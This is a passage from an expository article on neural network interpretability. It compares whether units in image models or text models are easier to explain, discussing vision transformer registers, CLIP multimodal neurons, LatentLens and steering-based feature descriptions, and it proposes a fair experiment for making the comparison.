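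Neighbouring pixels also tend to belong to the same object, so the part of a photograph that activates a unit is often a compact region that makes sense on its own. In text, the important words may be far apart, and a word such as "not" means little without the word it negates. Finally, blurring or blending images produces another image, but there is no token halfway between "green" and "red".

People recognize pictures quickly, and pictures can be blended, regardless of the network being explained. But the size of the region a unit responds to depends partly on the network, because attention lets a unit respond to much more of the input than a convolutional unit can. Most of the easily read image displays come from convolutional networks and most of the confusing text displays come from transformers, so comparing them changes both the input and the network. Researchers can separate the two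 effects by studying vision transformers and models that accept both pictures and text.

### The case that text is easier

Text is already divided into words, many of which name a concept, so someone describing a unit in a language model can often take a name from the passages it responds to. Images don't come with such names. Painters, photographers and lighting experts have terms for some visual structure, but most people recognise far more of it than they can name. One example is the latent in Stable Diffusion that responds to a diagonal composition. People also couldn't agree on a name for many of the units in *Network Dissection*.

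The names language supplies can also mislead researchers. Someone studying a language model often starts with a familiar concept and looks for the part of the model that handles it. If a unit fits the concept fairly well, the researcher has little reason to look further. If nothing fits, the researcher may conclude that the method has failed or that the model is disorderly. But training rewards any category that helps predict the next token, whether or not people have a word for it, so a capable model may well use many categories that seem strange to us. On this view, image models are a better place to learn how to deal with such categories, because nobody starts with a list of what the units should be.

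Some image models also have practical advantages. They can be much smaller than language models that do comparably impressive things. An image autoencoder should return exactly the picture it received, so anyone can measure its error at every pixel. For a language model, nobody knows the ideal probability of every possible next word. These are advantages of particular models more than of images, since text autoencoders also exist.

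If this argument is right, we would expect errors like those with the BERT neuron that seemed to respond to questions about songs and the latents that researchers mistook for "reasoning". But these errors don't show that text features are misnamed more often, because people also misname image units. The arguments for images and for text are also compatible, since pictures may be easier to *recognise* and text easier to *name*. Which is easier to explain would then depend on which of these a test requires.

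### Background patches that describe the whole image

Vision transformers also take images as input, but they are a different kind of network. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined the list of numbers that such a model holds for each image patch. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels or captions, most of these lists had a length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) below 100, but about 2 percent had a length above 150. These outliers were mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, first appeared about a third of the way through training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes.

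The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on single patches to find out what the outlier patches contain. The classifiers predicted a patch's position in the image with 41.7 percent accuracy from ordinary patches, but only 22.8 percent from outlier patches. Outlier patches were also worse for reconstructing their own pixels, but much better for identifying what was in the photograph as a whole. The table shows accuracy from one randomly chosen patch of each kind and from the class token, which represents the whole image.

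| What the classifier had to identify | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Type of flower | 59.5% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

A patch of empty sky can therefore reveal which aircraft is elsewhere in the picture. If a heat map for this model marks the sky, the viewer can't conclude that the unit responds to sky. The same process may explain why the "despair" latent in CLIP was most active on a patch of bare floor. The unit that responds to television shows but is active on the word "the" is a close parallel in text.

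A classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses the patch to store it. Darcet and colleagues then found stronger evidence by training models with a few extra tokens, called *registers*, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The outliers disappeared from the patches, as we would expect if the model had been using those patches as working space. A program that finds objects from the patch data, without labels, also improved for two of the three kinds of model. On one collection of photographs, its score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP.

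Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* and confirmed the main result for the largest DINOv2. They also found outliers in some much smaller models. In two of these, classifiers identified the ImageNet category about 10 percentage points more accurately from outlier patches than from ordinary ones. The loss of local information was less clear in the smaller models. In OpenCLIP-B, for example, classifiers located outlier patches correctly slightly more often than ordinary ones, although the average error was larger for outlier patches.

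The pattern changed in *hierarchical* vision transformers, which process an image at several scales or within local windows. In one of them, PVT-b2, the outlier patches were 100 percent accurate for identifying their position but less accurate than ordinary patches for identifying the category (63.5 against 69.3 percent). All the photographs were of the same kind, so the difference must come from the models. This is good evidence that the meaning of a highlighted region depends on the network as well as the picture.

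Researchers can remove the outliers without training a new model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons and shifts their effect to an added token. However, *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that once registers hold information about the whole image, the class token can draw on them instead of on the patches. A map of the patches would then look orderly but might not show where the model's summary of the image came from.

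Images therefore lose some of their advantage over text in transformers, though probably not most of it. Han and colleagues found that simple highlighting still works for most latents in CLIP.

### Units that respond to pictures and to words

Another way to separate the influences is to hold the unit fixed and change the input. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a version of CLIP that has a convolutional image network and was trained to match pictures with their captions. One neuron in that network responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, spiders and the written word "spider", which the network receives as a picture rather than as tokens. The comparison is still within one kind of input, but it shows what words can add to a display.

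For each neuron, Goh and colleagues looked at generated images, the top examples, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as pictures. A neuron for yellow responds to the colour and also to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". A reader can guess the name from those words, whereas a grid of yellow photographs might leave several possibilities open. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the researchers judged 76 percent to be interpretable. Another 18 percent responded to several things that were each interpretable, and 6 percent remained unclear. The researchers made these judgements themselves, and with so small a sample, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64 to 88 percent.

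Words written in an image can also change the model's answer. When "iPod" was written eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent. Someone who had labeled the relevant units by looking at ordinary photographs would not have predicted this.

According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same work, CLIP often recognises that a photograph comes from San Francisco, and sometimes even from a particular neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and attribution didn't break the recognition down into parts such as "California" and "city" either. They suspect that the information lies in a direction or a more complicated structure. This is only an anecdote, but in this case the model's internal categories don't seem to match a familiar name.

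Models that accept both text and images allow a more direct comparison. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which can also process images. The autoencoders' training data contained only text, but a latent that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of it. In a small test with the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, this latent was the most active of all in every language. Three other latents, for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, also responded to relevant images.

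Predicting which photographs activate a latent is a hard test for a name based on text. A description based on top passages can look right because of a quirk of the corpus, such as a phrase that all the passages share. Photographs don't contain that phrase, so it can't explain why the name also works for them. However, Templeton and colleagues chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the result doesn't show how common such latents are. People also both photograph and write about bridges and monuments, but latents for punctuation or the texture of fur may have no counterpart in the other kind of input.

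A language model trained only on text can still link pictures to words if another network converts the images into a form the model can accept. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons in such a model that respond to particular image features and promote related words.

### Reading image patches as words

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, used this kind of conversion to ask whether the image patches inside a language model can be put into words. In nine of their 15 models, they joined an existing image network to an existing language model and trained only the small network that connects them. This network turns each patch into a list of numbers that takes the place of a token's embedding. The language model never changed, so it had learned nothing new about pictures.

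Older methods compare a patch with entries in the model's vocabulary. *EmbeddingLens* looks for the most similar token embeddings, and *LogitLens* applies the matrix that the model uses to score the next token. LatentLens compares the patch with words *in context*. The researchers first ran about 3 million image captions through the language model and stored its internal states for the words, at eight different layers. For a patch with state $h$ and a stored word with state $r$, the similarity is

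$$\frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert},$$

and the method returns the words with the highest values, along with their captions. For one patch that shows part of a building, the closest match is "stories" in a caption about a "building with many stories". The vocabulary entry for "stories" can't distinguish the floors of a building from tales, but the word's state in that caption can.

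The language model GPT-5 then judged the results. It received the image, with the patch marked, and the five best words, and counted the patch as interpretable if at least one word fitted. A fitting word could name something visible in the patch, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5's judgements agreed substantially with human judgements on 1,020 cases (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

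| Method | Patches judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| LatentLens | 68% |
| EmbeddingLens | 32% |
| LogitLens | 24% |

These are averages over all 15 models and the layers tested. Among the six ready-made models, the LatentLens figure ranged from 33 percent to 86 percent, and two larger models had the lowest figures. The method worked nearly as well with 1 percent of the captions, so it doesn't depend on a perfect match. It also worked for patches from DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

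The choice of method matters. For an image patch containing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while LogitLens returned "potato", a plausible next word. A researcher who relied on LogitLens could easily have concluded that the patch had no clear meaning.

The comparison between the methods is convincing because the same judge scored all three by the same rule. The 68 percent is harder to interpret. One suitable word out of five is a lenient standard, especially when that word may describe another part of the picture. Captions also mainly mention things that have names. If a patch's state records the thickness of a line or the way light falls on a wall, LatentLens can only return the nearest word in a caption. A fitting word shows that some of the state can be named, but the state may also contain visual structure that has no name, and the result doesn't show how much. Krojer and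 colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study whether their interpretations help predict what the model does.

### Describing a visual unit from a blank image

Top examples are one source of wrong names, because a viewer tends to name the main object. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found a way to describe a visual unit without them. They trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 latents on the image networks inside two models that accept pictures and text, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. To describe a latent, they gave the model a plain white image and changed the image network's internal state at every position from $h$ to

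$$h + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the latent's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Then they asked the model to describe the image. Because the image is blank, anything specific in the answer should come from the latent. Random directions of the same length gave much worse descriptions, which supports this.

The researchers compared three sources for the description: steering on the white image, the latent's five top examples, and both together, with the direction added while the model processed the top examples. For the results given here, the top examples had heat maps showing where the latent was active. In one test, an image generator drew pictures from each description. The score is the probability that one of these pictures activates the latent more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph, so guessing gives 0.5.

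| Source of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top examples | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone was the weakest method, although descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. On a second test, which checked whether the described thing covers the same part of a photograph as the latent's activity, steering did about as well as top examples. Combining steering with top examples worked best overall. Descriptions of text units also improved when researchers combined top examples with a unit's effects on the output. This suggests that the weakness lies in top examples generally, not in pictures or text.

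Steering was most useful for backgrounds. For one latent, the model described a bird perched on a branch among blossoms from the top examples, but a dense cluster of thin branches with small dark berries when steered on the blank image. The researchers took the 300 latents in each model on which the two methods differed most in the second test. With heat maps, 125 of the 300 got an animal description from top examples and a background description from steering. When the researchers instead covered everything outside the active region, this happened for only 23 latents in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3.

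These counts come from latents chosen for disagreement, so they don't show how common the error is. They also depend on the steering description being right. But the large drop after covering the surroundings suggests that the describing model's output was based on whatever was most conspicuous in the photograph. However, covering the surroundings also lowered Gemma 3's score for top examples from 0.791 to 0.723.

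Pictures can seem clearer than they are, just as language can. A bird is easy to see and name, which makes it harder to notice that the unit responds to the branches. Steering also produced descriptions of visual structure that has no single familiar word, such as textures and blurred backgrounds that give a sense of depth. A language model can sometimes describe such structure in a sentence, but only if it has a way to express it.

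### What a fair comparison would measure

The human tests on images and texts can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict which photographs would excite a unit, while Cardoso and colleagues asked people to rate how closely constructed texts matched an explanation. A higher score on either test therefore doesn't show which kind of input is easier to explain.

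A fair comparison could start with latents that respond to both pictures and text, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Half of the participants would see the photographs that excite a latent most, and the other half would see the passages. Everyone would then predict which of two new inputs excites it more. Some of the new inputs should be photographs and some should be passages, which gives four groups:

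| References | New inputs | What success would require |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | Recognising a similar picture |
| Photographs | Passages | Finding the concept without matching appearances |
| Passages | Photographs | Finding the concept without matching words |
| Passages | Passages | Recognising similar text |

If people did better with photographs even when the new inputs were passages, photographs would be the better way to show what a unit responds to. If each kind of reference example helped only with its own kind of input, people would mostly be matching surface features. The difference in activation between the two inputs in a pair would have to be the same for pictures and text, because otherwise one version could be easier for reasons unrelated to the reference examples. The pairs should include near misses, such as another suspension bridge, and the experimenters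 should record how long people take, since speed is one of the main advantages claimed for pictures.

To separate recognising from naming, the participants could also write a description for other people to use in making the same predictions without seeing the references. Images might be easier than text when participants choose for themselves, but harder when they have to pass on what they learned in words. Finally, participants could predict how the model's answer changes when someone switches the latent off, because a person may recognise every bridge and still not know how the model uses the latent.

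The choice of latents would matter as much as the choice of tasks. Selecting latents that respond to both images and text favours famous places and other things with names, and would leave out textures, compositions, punctuation and grammar. The experimenters would therefore also need a random sample of latents that respond to only images or only text. They couldn't use the four-way design on that sample, but they could test whether an advantage found on latents for things like bridges holds for the less familiar latents that make text or images hard to explain.
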